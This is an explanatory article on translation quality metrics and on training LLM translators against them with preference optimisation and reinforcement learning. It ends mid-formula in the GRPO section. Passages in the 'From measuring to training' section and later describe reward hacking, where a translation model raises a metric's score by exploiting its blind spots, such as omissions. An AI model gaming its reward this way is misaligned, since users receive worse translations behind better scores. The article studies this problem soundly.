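# Reinforcement learning of large language model translators against COMET and quality-estimation rewards

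## What are translation metrics, and what does training against one mean?

Machine translation uses computers to translate text from one human language into another. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this work. They are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, note that LLM translations match or exceed human translations for certain languages and domains.

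A translation metric is a program that assigns a quality score to a translation. Researchers first wrote metrics to compare finished systems cheaply, but the scores can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning against a metric, the model translates a sentence several times, the metric scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Whether this yields better translations depends on how closely the score tracks quality, especially on the unusual outputs that training may produce.

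### A task without an answer key

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or test a piece of code, but it can't check a translation in the same way. Most sentences have many good translations, which differ in word order, vocabulary and tone, and nobody could list them all. The usual workaround is to have one reference translation, typically written by a human, stand in for all the acceptable ones.

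A lexical metric measures how much an output overlaps with the reference. BLEU, the best known, calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. chrF similarly compares sequences of characters, and spBLEU compares sequences of word fragments.

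The documentation for COMET, a family of metrics from the translation company Unbabel, includes an example based on the Chinese message "10 到 15 分钟可以送到吗", which asks whether a delivery can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The reference translation is "Can it be delivered between 10 to 15 minutes?" One candidate reads "Can it be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes?" and another "Can I receive my food in 10 to 15 minutes?" Either would work as a message to a restaurant. BLEU, with the question mark counted as a word, gives the first about 66 out of 100 and the second about 37, because the second shares only its opening word and its last few words with the reference. By contrast, xCOMET, one of Unbabel's learned metrics, is a neural network trained on human ratings. It scores the "food" version at 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1, so the closer wording could beat it by 0.02 at most. It marks one minor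 error, the words "my food", which have no counterpart in the Chinese.

The same page has a Portuguese message with the same meaning and the candidate translation "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?", which wrongly turns a delivery time into a duration. Its BLEU score against the same reference is about 43, higher than the valid "food" sentence's. xCOMET correctly scores the "food" sentence higher, but it still gives the mistranslation 0.96.

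Learned metrics, too, sometimes penalize a good translation for being worded differently from the reference. In an example from Hugging Face's *Metric Card for COMET*, the German source is "Dem Feuer konnte Einhalt geboten werden" and the reference is "They were able to control the fire". A version of COMET gives "The fire could be stopped", a good translation, only 0.19. It gives a copy of the reference 1.0 and the unrelated sentence "The girl went for a walk" 0.00.

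Single sentences prove little, but word counting also causes problems over whole test sets. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) compared ordinary references with paraphrased ones. BLEU scores were much lower with the paraphrases but agreed better with human judgement. The long runs of matching words that produce high BLEU scores tend to appear when the output and the reference both keep the source's sentence structure. Translators keep that structure out of habit, and it has little to do with whether a translation is correct.

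### The human ratings underneath

Learned metrics are trained to predict human judgements. Most of these judgements come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which collects ratings of the systems that enter its competitions.

In direct assessment (DA), an annotator gives a translation a single score from 0 to 100. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) describes 0 as a completely inadequate translation and 100 as a perfect one. Most raters are not experts, and some are stricter than others, so metric builders often convert the ratings to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each rating is above or below that rater's average.

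Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each faulty stretch of text instead of giving an overall impression, and records the type of error (such as accuracy or fluency) and its severity. In the WMT data, a minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5. The score is the total, so 0 means the translator found no errors. Since 2024, WMT has also used a hybrid called ESA, in which expert raters mark errors and their severity and then give a score from 0 to 100.

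MQM ratings are better evidence than DA ratings, but they are scarcer. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) report in *MetricX-24* that DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs, while MQM ratings, which take far more time and money to collect, cover only a few. For most of the world's languages, a learned metric therefore extrapolates from ratings of other languages. Unbabel lists about a hundred languages that COMET's underlying network covers and says results for any others are unreliable.

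### How COMET works

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. An encoder is a network that converts text into vectors, or lists of numbers. A multilingual encoder places text from many languages in the same vector space, so sentences with similar meanings tend to lie near each other whatever their language.

The encoder processes three texts separately: the source, the output under test and the reference. Each of its layers produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). A pooling layer then mixes the layers, with weights that training sets, and averages over the tokens. That leaves one vector per text: s for the source, h for the output (the "hypothesis", in the field's jargon) and r for the reference. COMET joins these into one long vector,

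x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element and the bars take absolute differences. If the output and the reference mean the same thing, |h−r| should be small. The vector s does not appear by itself, because it added next to nothing in early tests.

A small regression network turns x into a single number. Training adjusts this network, and after a first pass the encoder too, to minimise the squared difference between that number and the human score. COMET therefore learns to predict the score a human rater would give, without any explicit rules about translation.

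From the beginning, COMET predicted human judgements better than BLEU, which counts matching words. In the 2019 WMT data for English to German, BLEU matched human raters' choice of the better of two translations about 62 per cent of the time, and the COMET version trained on MQM scores did so about 70 per cent of the time. These percentages follow from the rank correlations of 0.248 and 0.398 that Rei and colleagues report. The "COMET" scores in current papers usually come from a 2022 successor, trained on direct assessments from 2017 to 2020.

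### Scoring without a reference

Quality estimation (QE) means scoring a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. The standard tool is COMETKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues built for WMT's QE competition (*CometKiwi*, 2022). COMETKiwi drops the reference from COMET's formula and also encodes the source and output together as one text, so that the network can relate individual words in one to words in the other. A small regression network then turns the vector at the first position, which represents the whole pair, into a score. Training began with 657,000 rated translations that had references attached, and only later used sources and outputs alone.

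Metrics are somewhat less accurate without a reference translation, though the gap is smaller in newer metrics. *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) tabulates how well metrics reproduced the human rankings at WMT in 2024. COMET scored about 0.69, the reference-free COMETKiwi 0.64, and BLEU 0.59. MetricX-24 scored 0.721 with the reference and 0.714 without it.

The reference also showed which language the output should be in. COMETKiwi's input doesn't specify this, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the metric as inherently incapable of distinguishing output languages.

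### BLEURT, xCOMET and MetricX

BLEURT compares the output with the reference and ignores the source. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) had only a few thousand human ratings in some of their training sets, so they first trained BLEURT on artificial data. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered sentences by blanking out words and refilling the gaps, translating into another language and back, and deleting words. The network learned to predict several automatic measures of similarity between each original and its altered copy before it was trained on human ratings.

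xCOMET adds an explanation to the score. For every token in the output it predicts whether the token is fine or belongs to a minor, major or critical error. It then computes a penalty in the manner of MQM,

e = (minor errors) + 5 × (major errors) + 10 × (critical errors),

and converts this to (25 − e)/25, or to 0 once e reaches 25. An output with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7 and thus a converted score of 0.72. When a reference is available, the final score is a weighted average of this figure (weight 2/9) and three direct predictions of quality: one from the source (1/9), one from the reference (1/3) and one from both together (1/3).

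Google's MetricX predicts the MQM penalty directly. The 2024 version is a 13-billion-parameter network that accepts the source, the reference or both. Google trained it first on direct assessments and then mostly on MQM, adding artificial failures because ordinary rating data contains too few to learn from. These carried fixed penalties of 25 points for an empty output, gibberish or a fluent but unrelated sentence, and 1 point for missing final punctuation. When the second stage used MQM alone, the model ranked a genuine translation above an empty string only 51 per cent of the time. Adding direct assessments and the artificial examples raised this to 97 per cent. MetricX-25 uses a newer base model, Gemma 3, and its input includes the names of the source and target languages.

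### Reading the scores

The metrics use different scales, and MetricX is the only one where a lower score is better. The table's last two columns, from Anugraha and colleagues, show how accurately each metric ranks whole systems and single translations, measured against MQM ratings at WMT 2024.

| Metric | Compares the output with | Scale | Better is | Accuracy, systems | Accuracy, single translations |
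|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 0 to 100 | higher | 0.663 | 0.515 |
| BLEURT | reference | no fixed limits | higher | 0.821 | 0.550 |
| COMET (2022) | source and reference | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.833 | 0.557 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | source | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.738 | 0.532 |
| xCOMET | source and reference | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.862 | 0.576 |
| MetricX-24 | source and reference | 0 to 25 | lower | 0.857 | 0.586 |
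| MetricX-24, no reference | source | 0 to 25 | lower | 0.847 | 0.580 |

The gap between the last two columns matters a good deal for training. Averaged over a test set, many of a metric's errors cancel out, and the better learned metrics rank systems well. A training procedure has no such luxury, because it acts on the scores of single translations, where even the best metric in the table reaches only 0.586. (That measure also gives credit for correctly predicted ties, so 0.5 is not the level of a coin toss.)

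MetricX predicts a penalty, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst score. Maximising the raw score would teach the model to make errors, so some papers negate it before using it as a reward, and others flip and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. With negation, a fall in MetricX from 3 to 2 becomes a rise in reward from −3 to −2. MetricX-25 removed the upper limit of 25 because human raters can now assign more than 25 penalty points to a long passage.

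Nearly all COMET scores of interest fall near the top of its 0-to-1 scale, so many papers multiply them by 100 and speak of points. Zouhar and colleagues scored a real system from the 2023 competition in four translation directions and got averages between 0.80 and 0.86. A file of empty lines still got between 0.34 and 0.39. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, cite an estimate that when two systems differ by more than one COMET point, humans would prefer the higher-scoring one over 90 per cent of the time. They add that this estimate is probably too high when COMET was used in developing one of the systems, a distortion they call metric interference.

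Scores from different papers may not be comparable. The same English-to-German output received 0.796 from an outdated version of the COMET software and 0.837 from a current one. Scores also depend on the language pair. Average human ratings in the WMT data range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, on a 0-to-1 scale, and a metric trained on those ratings can learn these differences between language pairs as well as differences in translation quality. COMET models from before 2022 predict z-scores, which have no upper limit, so they can give a reward of 2.84.

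### From measuring to training

Researchers train models on metric scores mostly because the alternatives are expensive. Human raters could in principle judge every output during training, but a training run can require hundreds of thousands of judgements, and Juraska and colleagues consider human studies too slow and costly even for regular comparisons of finished models.

The usual way to teach a model to translate is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example translations. SFT needs parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), which is scarce for most languages. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on 2 million sentence pairs for translation between English and Chinese or German, and on 200,000 for translation between Ukrainian and English or Czech. SFT also suits translation poorly because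 a sentence can have many good translations, and SFT pushes the model towards the one in the example without giving credit for equally good alternatives.

A QE metric scores a translation using only the source text, without a reference translation. After fine-tuning their translation model, He and colleagues trained it further on about 85,000 source sentences without translations, using a QE model to score its output. COMET can also score a model's output, but only for sentences that have a reference.

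In this kind of training the translation model is the policy: a probability distribution P(y|x) over possible outputs y for a source text x. The reward r(x, y) is the number that training tries to raise, here a metric score with any penalties applied. SFT raises the probability of an example translation that somebody has supplied. Reinforcement learning instead raises the expected reward,

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the source texts and y drawn from P(y|x).

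The important difference from SFT is that y comes from the model rather than the training data, so training can reinforce any output that the metric scores highly.

Training translation systems against a metric predates LLMs. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation networks with sentence-level BLEU as the reward, as a substitute for human feedback. *Beyond BLEU* (2019) compared this with training on a reward based on similarity of meaning. It includes an example in which the BLEU-trained system's translation negates the reference but still gets a higher BLEU score than the other system's translation. Learned metrics began to replace BLEU as the reward in about 2022.

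Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its faults rather than by translating better. It requires no intent. If a policy sometimes produces a kind of bad output that the metric overrates, those samples can outscore samples that it rates accurately. Training then makes them more probable, and the next round contains more of them. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward still rises while translation quality falls. He et al. connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

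Learned metrics are vulnerable to this because they are trained on human ratings of output from systems entered in a translation competition, and most of that output is at least an attempt to translate the given sentence. An accuracy figure from WMT describes how a metric behaves on that kind of text. Reinforcement learning can move a policy far away from it, towards outputs that no rater ever scored but that the metric will still score.

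## How are metric scores turned into preference pairs?

One way to train on metric scores is to compute them all in advance. Researchers collect several translations of each source sentence, score them with a metric, and label the best one "chosen" and the worst one "rejected". Training then makes the chosen translation more probable relative to the rejected one. This is called preference optimisation, and it is "offline" when the set of pairs stays fixed during training. Because the metric never scores the model's new outputs, the model can't earn a high reward for strange ones. It can still learn the metric's mistakes, because they affect which translations are labelled chosen and rejected.

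Much of the work on LLM translators builds on *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method of the same name (CPO).

### One pair, worked through

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues took their sentences from FLORES-200, a test set that has the same sentences in about 200 languages. Each source sentence had three candidate translations: the reference translation, one from OpenAI's GPT-4, and one from ALMA-13B-LoRA, the 13-billion-parameter translation model they wanted to improve. They scored all three with two large QE metrics, xCOMET run without a reference and COMETKiwi-XXL, a 10-billion-parameter version of COMETKiwi. They then averaged the two scores, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates as the preference pair, and discarded the middle one.

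One of their examples is a Chinese sentence about a man called Martelly, who has won a place on Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) five times in four years. The reference translation is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4's version spells out the council's name and mentions Haiti. ALMA's also has the full name, but it leaves out Haiti and has the council selecting Martelly. Suppose the metrics gave these scores (the numbers are invented):

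| Candidate | COMETKiwi-XXL | xCOMET | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 96 | 92 | chosen |
| ALMA | 84 | 92 | 88 | discarded |
| Reference translation | 70 | 80 | 75 | rejected |

Training then uses only the preference labels, not the scores, so a pair scored 92 and 75 counts as much as a pair scored 92 and 91.

### The DPO loss

CPO is a modification of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a general method for training LLMs on pairs. Write y_w for the chosen output, y_l for the rejected one, π for the policy, and π_ref for the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. (The reference model has nothing to do with the reference translation.) The DPO loss is

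L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

Each ratio measures how much more probable an output has become since training began. The function σ maps the difference between the two ratios to a number from 0 to 1, which can be read as the probability that the chosen output is preferred to the rejected one. The loss is small when this number is close to 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how strongly a given change in probability counts.

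At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose the policy initially assigns a log-probability of −20 to GPT-4's sentence, the chosen output, and −16 to the reference translation, the rejected one, and that training moves these to −14 and −22. The chosen output's log-probability has risen by 6 and the rejected one's has fallen by 6, a difference of 12. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives 1.2, and the loss falls to −log σ(1.2), or about 0.26.

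A weakness of this loss is that it depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs. If the chosen output's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected one's by 22, the loss would fall as much as for any other change that widened the gap by 12, even though the policy would be less likely to produce either translation. The lost probability would move to other outputs, and nothing in the formula ensures that those are good translations.

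### What CPO drops and what it adds

DPO keeps two models in memory and runs both on every pair, which roughly doubles the cost. CPO drops the reference model. If π_ref gave every output the same probability, its two terms would cancel, and what remains is the first part of the CPO loss. The second part is an ordinary SFT term on the chosen output:

L_CPO = −E[log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x))] − E[log π(y_w|x)].

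In the Martelly example, the first part falls from about 0.91 to about 0.37. It starts at the higher value because the policy initially assigns the rejected sentence a higher probability than the chosen one. The second part falls from 20 to 14. If the chosen sentence's log-probability had dropped by 10 instead, the second part would have risen to 30, so CPO, unlike DPO, penalizes this failure.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dropping the reference model. They prove that the first part of the CPO loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a version of the DPO loss, so minimizing it also limits the DPO loss. The proof assumes that the reference model is an ideal policy whose outputs exactly follow the distribution of the chosen translations. Nobody has such a policy, and the usual reference is the model from before training. The experiments are therefore better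 evidence for CPO than the theorem. Training with only one of the two parts of the loss gave worse results, and adding the SFT term to DPO improved DPO considerably.

### Did the reference translations deserve to lose?

The case for CPO began with the finding that human reference translations often score lower than model translations. SFT on references makes sense only if they are better than what the model already produces. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues compared the FLORES-200 references for five languages (German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian) with translations by ALMA and GPT-4. For translation into English, the references averaged 85.3 on COMETKiwi-XXL, against 88.3 for ALMA and 89.2 for GPT-4. ALMA's translation outscored the reference in 73 per cent of cases on that metric and in 60 per cent on xCOMET.

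Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) mention in *X-ALMA*, a follow-up to CPO, that all the languages in FLORES-200 share the same English source sentences. So when the direction is Chinese to English, the "reference translation" is the original, and the "source" is a human translation of it. In the example, the English sentence is about the fifth electoral council of Michel Martelly's presidency of Haiti. The Chinese translator spelled out the abbreviation for the council and mistakenly made Martelly a member of it. GPT-4 then translated the Chinese faithfully. Given the Chinese source, a QE metric is right to score GPT-4's translation above the English original, but the example isn't evidence that humans translate badly.

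In translation from English, where the references are themselves translations, they scored slightly higher on average than both models' outputs, but COMETKiwi-XXL still scored 42 per cent of ALMA's outputs and 49 per cent of GPT-4's above the reference. Some of those references are surely flawed, while others will be good translations that the metric underrates, and we can't tell which are which from the scores alone.

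### ALMA-R

The training set was small: about 2,000 sentences in each of ten directions, plus some 1,000 pairs with human labels, which made little difference. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues went through it once, updating 12 million added weights, about 0.1 per cent of the model's size. They named the result ALMA-13B-R. These are its average scores for translation out of English on test sets from WMT 2021 and 2022:

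| Model | BLEU | COMET | COMETKiwi-XXL | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on the chosen outputs | 30.90 | 87.07 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 30.87 | 86.77 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| CPO (ALMA-R) | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 | 94.05 |
| GPT-4 | 33.23 | 87.68 | 83.83 | 93.23 |

A 13-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4 on the learned metrics when translating out of English. Into English it came close, scoring 89.11 on xCOMET against GPT-4's 89.41. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs alone produced about 70 per cent of the into-English xCOMET gain, so the rejected translations mattered mostly when translating out of English.

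BLEU fell by almost five points for translation out of English. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues think BLEU is outdated for strong models, which can word a good translation in many ways. That objection is fair, but the two metrics with the largest gains, COMETKiwi-XXL and xCOMET, are also the ones used to pick the training pairs.

The researchers knew this and ran several checks. When they rebuilt the pairs with only one of the two metrics, the other improved almost as much. BLEURT, which comes from a different family of metrics, also went up. They also argued that CPO's gains can't come from metric bias alone, because DPO and SFT used the same pairs without raising the scores for translation out of English. This last argument is weak because DPO and SFT may have been worse at moving the model towards what the metrics score highly, so their failure is little evidence about the source of CPO's gains.

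Human ratings are the best evidence that ALMA-R translates better than ALMA. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese-to-English translations from each model on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced them. ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R 5.16. ALMA-R's translation was better in about 37 per cent of cases, worse in 22 per cent, and tied in the rest. The improvement was therefore real for Chinese-to-English, but nobody rated the translations out of English, where the metrics disagreed most.

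The rejected translations also had to be good. When the researchers replaced them with copies of the chosen translations that had words deleted at random or swapped, the COMETKiwi-XXL score for translation from English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13. A model that already writes fluently learns little from being trained to avoid scrambled sentences.

### One system's candidates or several?

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (September 2024), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues studied the components of CPO. They kept the ALMA model and the FLORES-200 sentences but built the pairs with one metric at a time, to see how this affected scores on the other metrics. They also varied the source of the candidates. The table shows their WMT 2022 results for translation out of English, with pairs chosen by xCOMET without a reference.

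| Training | xCOMET | COMETKiwi-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT, candidates from ALMA, GPT-4 and references | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, same candidates | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, without the references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, ALMA's own samples only | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| CPO, ALMA's own samples, tuned | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

CPO beat SFT on the metric used to choose the pairs, both here and in translation into English, where CPO raised xCOMET from 87.80 to 89.95 and SFT raised it to 89.13. COMETKiwi-XXL also improved, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because learned metrics are trained on similar human ratings and so tend to share errors. Gains on one metric also didn't carry over evenly to the other. When COMETKiwi-XXL was used to choose the pairs, CPO raised that metric by 2.5 points in translation out of English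 but raised xCOMET by only 0.3, less than SFT did.

In translation out of English, chrF, a lexical metric, fell by 1.8 points under CPO but rose under SFT. Removing the reference translations from the candidate pool eliminated the drop, but also about two thirds of the COMETKiwi-XXL gain. Much of that gain therefore depended on including human references in the pairs, and it was accompanied by a shift away from the references' wording.

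The results were odder when the reference was always the chosen translation. SFT on those references raised xCOMET slightly, but CPO on the pairs lowered xCOMET for translation out of English from 91.91 to 86.97, and chrF from 49.49 to 39.81. The drop in chrF means the model's wording moved further from human references, even though every training pair marked a human reference as the better translation.

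For the last two rows of the table, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues dropped the other systems and sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA itself. They required the chosen sample to score at least as high as ALMA's ordinary output, and the rejected sample to score no higher than that output. The neural metrics rose nearly as much as with three systems, and chrF barely fell. One likely reason is that two samples from the same model share its style. A GPT-4 output and a human reference differ in more than quality, and CPO can learn those other differences too.

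Sampling also lets researchers control the gap between the two translations. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built nine datasets with different average scores. In the best one, the chosen translations scored about 105 per cent as high as ALMA's ordinary output, and the rejected ones about 90 per cent. Rejected translations that were much worse than that, or nearly as good as the chosen ones, did harm. The study used only automatic metrics, so we can't tell how much of the drop in chrF came from harmless rewording.

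### Direct Quality Optimization

Also in September 2024, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues at the translation company LILT published *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*. They built all their pairs from a model's own samples and had professional translators check the result. The model, an older kind of translation network rather than an LLM, has 500 million parameters and translates from English into 30 languages.

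Direct Quality Optimization (DQO) starts with 8,000 English segments. The model samples 64 translations of each segment into one of five languages (Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish) and produces one more by greedy search. COMETKiwi scores all 65. The highest-scoring translation becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is picked at random from those that score at least 0.005 lower, and if there are none, the segment yields no pair. DPO then trains the model on the pairs for eight passes. The cycle runs five times with new segments and samples, which makes DQO partly online, but the reference model in the DPO loss remains the original one.

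The margin of 0.005, only half a point on the 100-point scale, excludes pairs whose difference in score is probably noise. Picking the rejected translation at random gives a mixture of large and small gaps, whereas always taking the worst of 65 would mostly give pairs in which one translation is obviously worse.

Because the training targeted COMETKiwi directly, Uhlig and colleagues used other metrics to check for reward hacking. On one test set, averaged over all 30 languages, COMETKiwi rose from 0.839 to 0.851, COMET from 0.874 to 0.887, BLEURT from 0.761 to 0.779 and BLEU from 34.2 to 35.3. BLEU rose in every language except Hindi, where it fell by 0.4 points although the learned metrics improved. ALMA-R, by contrast, lost five BLEU points. This difference fits the finding about single-system candidates, though DQO also differs from CPO in its loss, model and use of repeated sampling.

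Professional translators then marked errors in 100 segments each of Japanese and Lithuanian, neither of which was among the five languages used in preference training. The average MQM penalty fell from 6.3 to 5.2 in Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 in Lithuanian, and both changes were statistically significant. In Latvian, also absent from preference training, the model began to respell foreign names consistently by Latvian rules, so that "Louis Jourdain" became "Luiss Džordēns". It could not have learned this from another language. Uhlig and colleagues infer that the model had already learned these rules but applied them inconsistently because its original training data did. If so, preference training made the model more reliable at applying what it had already learned, which may explain why so few pairs were enough.

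### Over-rejection

Xu, Murray and colleagues ran into CPO's instability while building X-ALMA, a translation model for 50 languages. They trace it to the similarity between good translations of the same sentence, which often differ by only a few words, whereas two answers to an open-ended question may have almost nothing in common. In 80 per cent of their translation pairs, the log-probabilities of the two outputs differed by at most 20, compared with about 300 for question-answering pairs.

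However, the loss lowers the probability of the whole rejected translation, including the words it shares with the chosen one. The model then drifts away from the wording and style of both, which Xu, Murray and colleagues call over-rejection. Most of the resulting rewordings are still correct, but a few contain new errors. Over-rejection would also explain the odd ten-point drop in chrF when references were the chosen outputs.

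Their remedy, Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), weakens the push when the two translations look alike to the model. It multiplies the rejected term of the CPO loss by a factor τ between 0 and 1:

L_ARPO = −E[log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − τ β log π(y_l|x)) + log π(y_w|x)],

τ = min(e^(ηz) − 1, 1).

Here z is the absolute difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per token, and η is 1.5. If z is 0.1, τ is about 0.16, and the rejected translation has little effect on the loss. Once z reaches about 0.46, τ is 1 and the loss is the same as CPO's.

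When translating from English into the hardest group of languages in the comparison, which includes Chinese, Finnish, Georgian and Korean, the model scored 26.5 BLEU and 90.1 COMET after SFT. CPO left COMET almost unchanged at 90.2 but cut BLEU to 22.2. ARPO raised both, to 27.8 and 90.6. Plain DPO reduced BLEU to below 1 and COMET to 53.6, while DPO with an added SFT term scored 23.5 BLEU and 90.2 COMET. Across all 50 languages, ARPO improved COMET over SFT in every direction, usually by less than one point.

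Xu, Murray and colleagues did not use QE metrics to rank translations for these pairs, because they wanted to evaluate with the same metrics. They always labelled the reference translation as chosen and X-ALMA's own output as rejected. For widely spoken languages, they added pairs in which the chosen text was GPT-4o's correction of that output. Every pair therefore trained the model to make its own output less likely, which is an especially harsh setting. ARPO's advantage may be smaller when both translations in a pair are the model's own samples.

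### What later work changed

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ALMA-13B-R scores 85.3 on xCOMET on WMT 2023 data, while GemmaX2-28-9B, a newer and smaller model, scores 87.2 before any preference training. Preference training still helps newer models, but recent work focuses more on the pairs than on the loss.

Wang and colleagues trained GemmaX2 with five preference losses on pairs ranked by COMETKiwi-XXL. Four of the losses, including DPO and CPO, produced xCOMET scores between 88.4 and 88.7, and the fifth produced 87.9. DPO and a related loss, SimPO, had both collapsed in the X-ALMA experiment but worked normally here. The most likely explanation is that half the candidates came from GemmaX2 itself and half from GPT-4o-mini, so the chosen translation could come from either model.

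*CLewR* (2026) keeps ARPO but changes how it measures similarity. ARPO's τ is close to 0 when two translations have the same average log-probability, even if they are quite different. Replacing z with a distance computed from translation metrics brought further gains, as did ordering the pairs into a curriculum. The experiments covered six Romance languages and Chinese. The method does not specifically address biases in the data.

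A better loss function can't correct preference pairs that the metric has mislabeled. Random errors would partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but the model learns systematic ones.

Wang and colleagues tested xCOMET and COMETKiwi-XXL on HalOmi, a collection of translations in which humans had marked omissions and invented content. Both metrics identified very bad and near-perfect translations. But when a translation conveyed roughly 30 to 80 per cent of the source's content, the scores did not track how much was missing, and fluent translations with serious gaps often scored well. MetricX-24 had the same fault. Preference training on such scores barely reduced these partial errors, which affected 6.2 per cent of outputs after SFT and 6.1 per cent after CPO.

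M2PO has an LLM sort each candidate into one of four levels of faithfulness and multiplies its COMETKiwi-XXL score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 accordingly. A fluent translation that scores 90 but omits much of the source might drop to 27, well below a complete one that scores 80. M2PO then ranks eight candidates and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, giving more weight to pairs with larger gaps. The ranking also takes into account the translation model's own confidence in each candidate, which counts for more as training goes on.

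Partial errors fell to 3.0 per cent. xCOMET rose to 89.7, from 88.6 with CPO, and the average share of source content preserved in translation rose to 97.9 per cent, from 97.1. When the researchers removed only the faithfulness multiplier, xCOMET was still 89.3, but the share of content preserved fell to 97.0 per cent, just below CPO's. That gap is small, but it is what we would expect if the other additions had mostly raised the model's score on a metric that fails to detect omissions.

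An LLM judge also measured the content shares, and it may agree too readily with the LLM that sorted the training candidates. Wang and colleagues therefore had experts rate 450 translations from English without knowing which system produced them. The experts rated 73 per cent of the original GemmaX2's translations as fully faithful, compared with 89 per cent after M2PO training. The average quality rating rose from 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5. The experts did not rate a CPO-trained model, so their ratings support M2PO as a whole, but only automatic scores support the faithfulness multiplier in particular.

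## How does a translator learn from scored samples of its own output?

A fixed set of preference pairs goes out of date as the model changes. Online methods instead sample and score new translations from the current model after every update. Research on LLM translators often uses two such algorithms, RAFT and GRPO.

### RAFT copies the best sample

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed reward-ranked fine-tuning as a simple alternative to the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, which were often unstable. Each round has three steps:

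1. Take a batch of source texts. For each text x, sample k candidate translations y_1, …, y_k from the current policy π(y|x).
2. Score every candidate and keep the one with the highest reward, y* = argmax r(x, y_j).
3. Fine-tune the policy on the pairs (x, y*), as in ordinary SFT.

The next round starts from the fine-tuned policy. If training goes well, the model learns to produce in one attempt the kind of translation that used to be the best of its k samples.

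He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLM for ten rounds, each with a batch of 1,024 source sentences and eight candidate translations per sentence. The run therefore needed only about 10,000 of the 85,000 sentences they had collected, but the QE model scored about 82,000 translations. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the candidates are, to 0.85. Much higher temperatures made the trained model worse, and adding more candidates brought diminishing gains.

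RAFT uses only the order of the scores. The top candidate has the same effect on training whether it leads by 0.001 or 0.2, and multiplying every reward by 100 would change nothing. RAFT discards the other seven candidates, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad translation.

### GRPO compares the samples with one another

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) learns from every sampled output in a group, including the low-scoring ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and translation researchers soon adopted it.

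For each source text x, the policy samples a group of G outputs y_1, …, y_G, and the metric gives them rewards r_1, …, r_G. Each output then receives an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Here mean is the group's average reward and std its standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It does this by maximising

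J = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t ( min(ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) − β D_i,t ) ],

ρ_i,t = π(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t) / π_old(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t).

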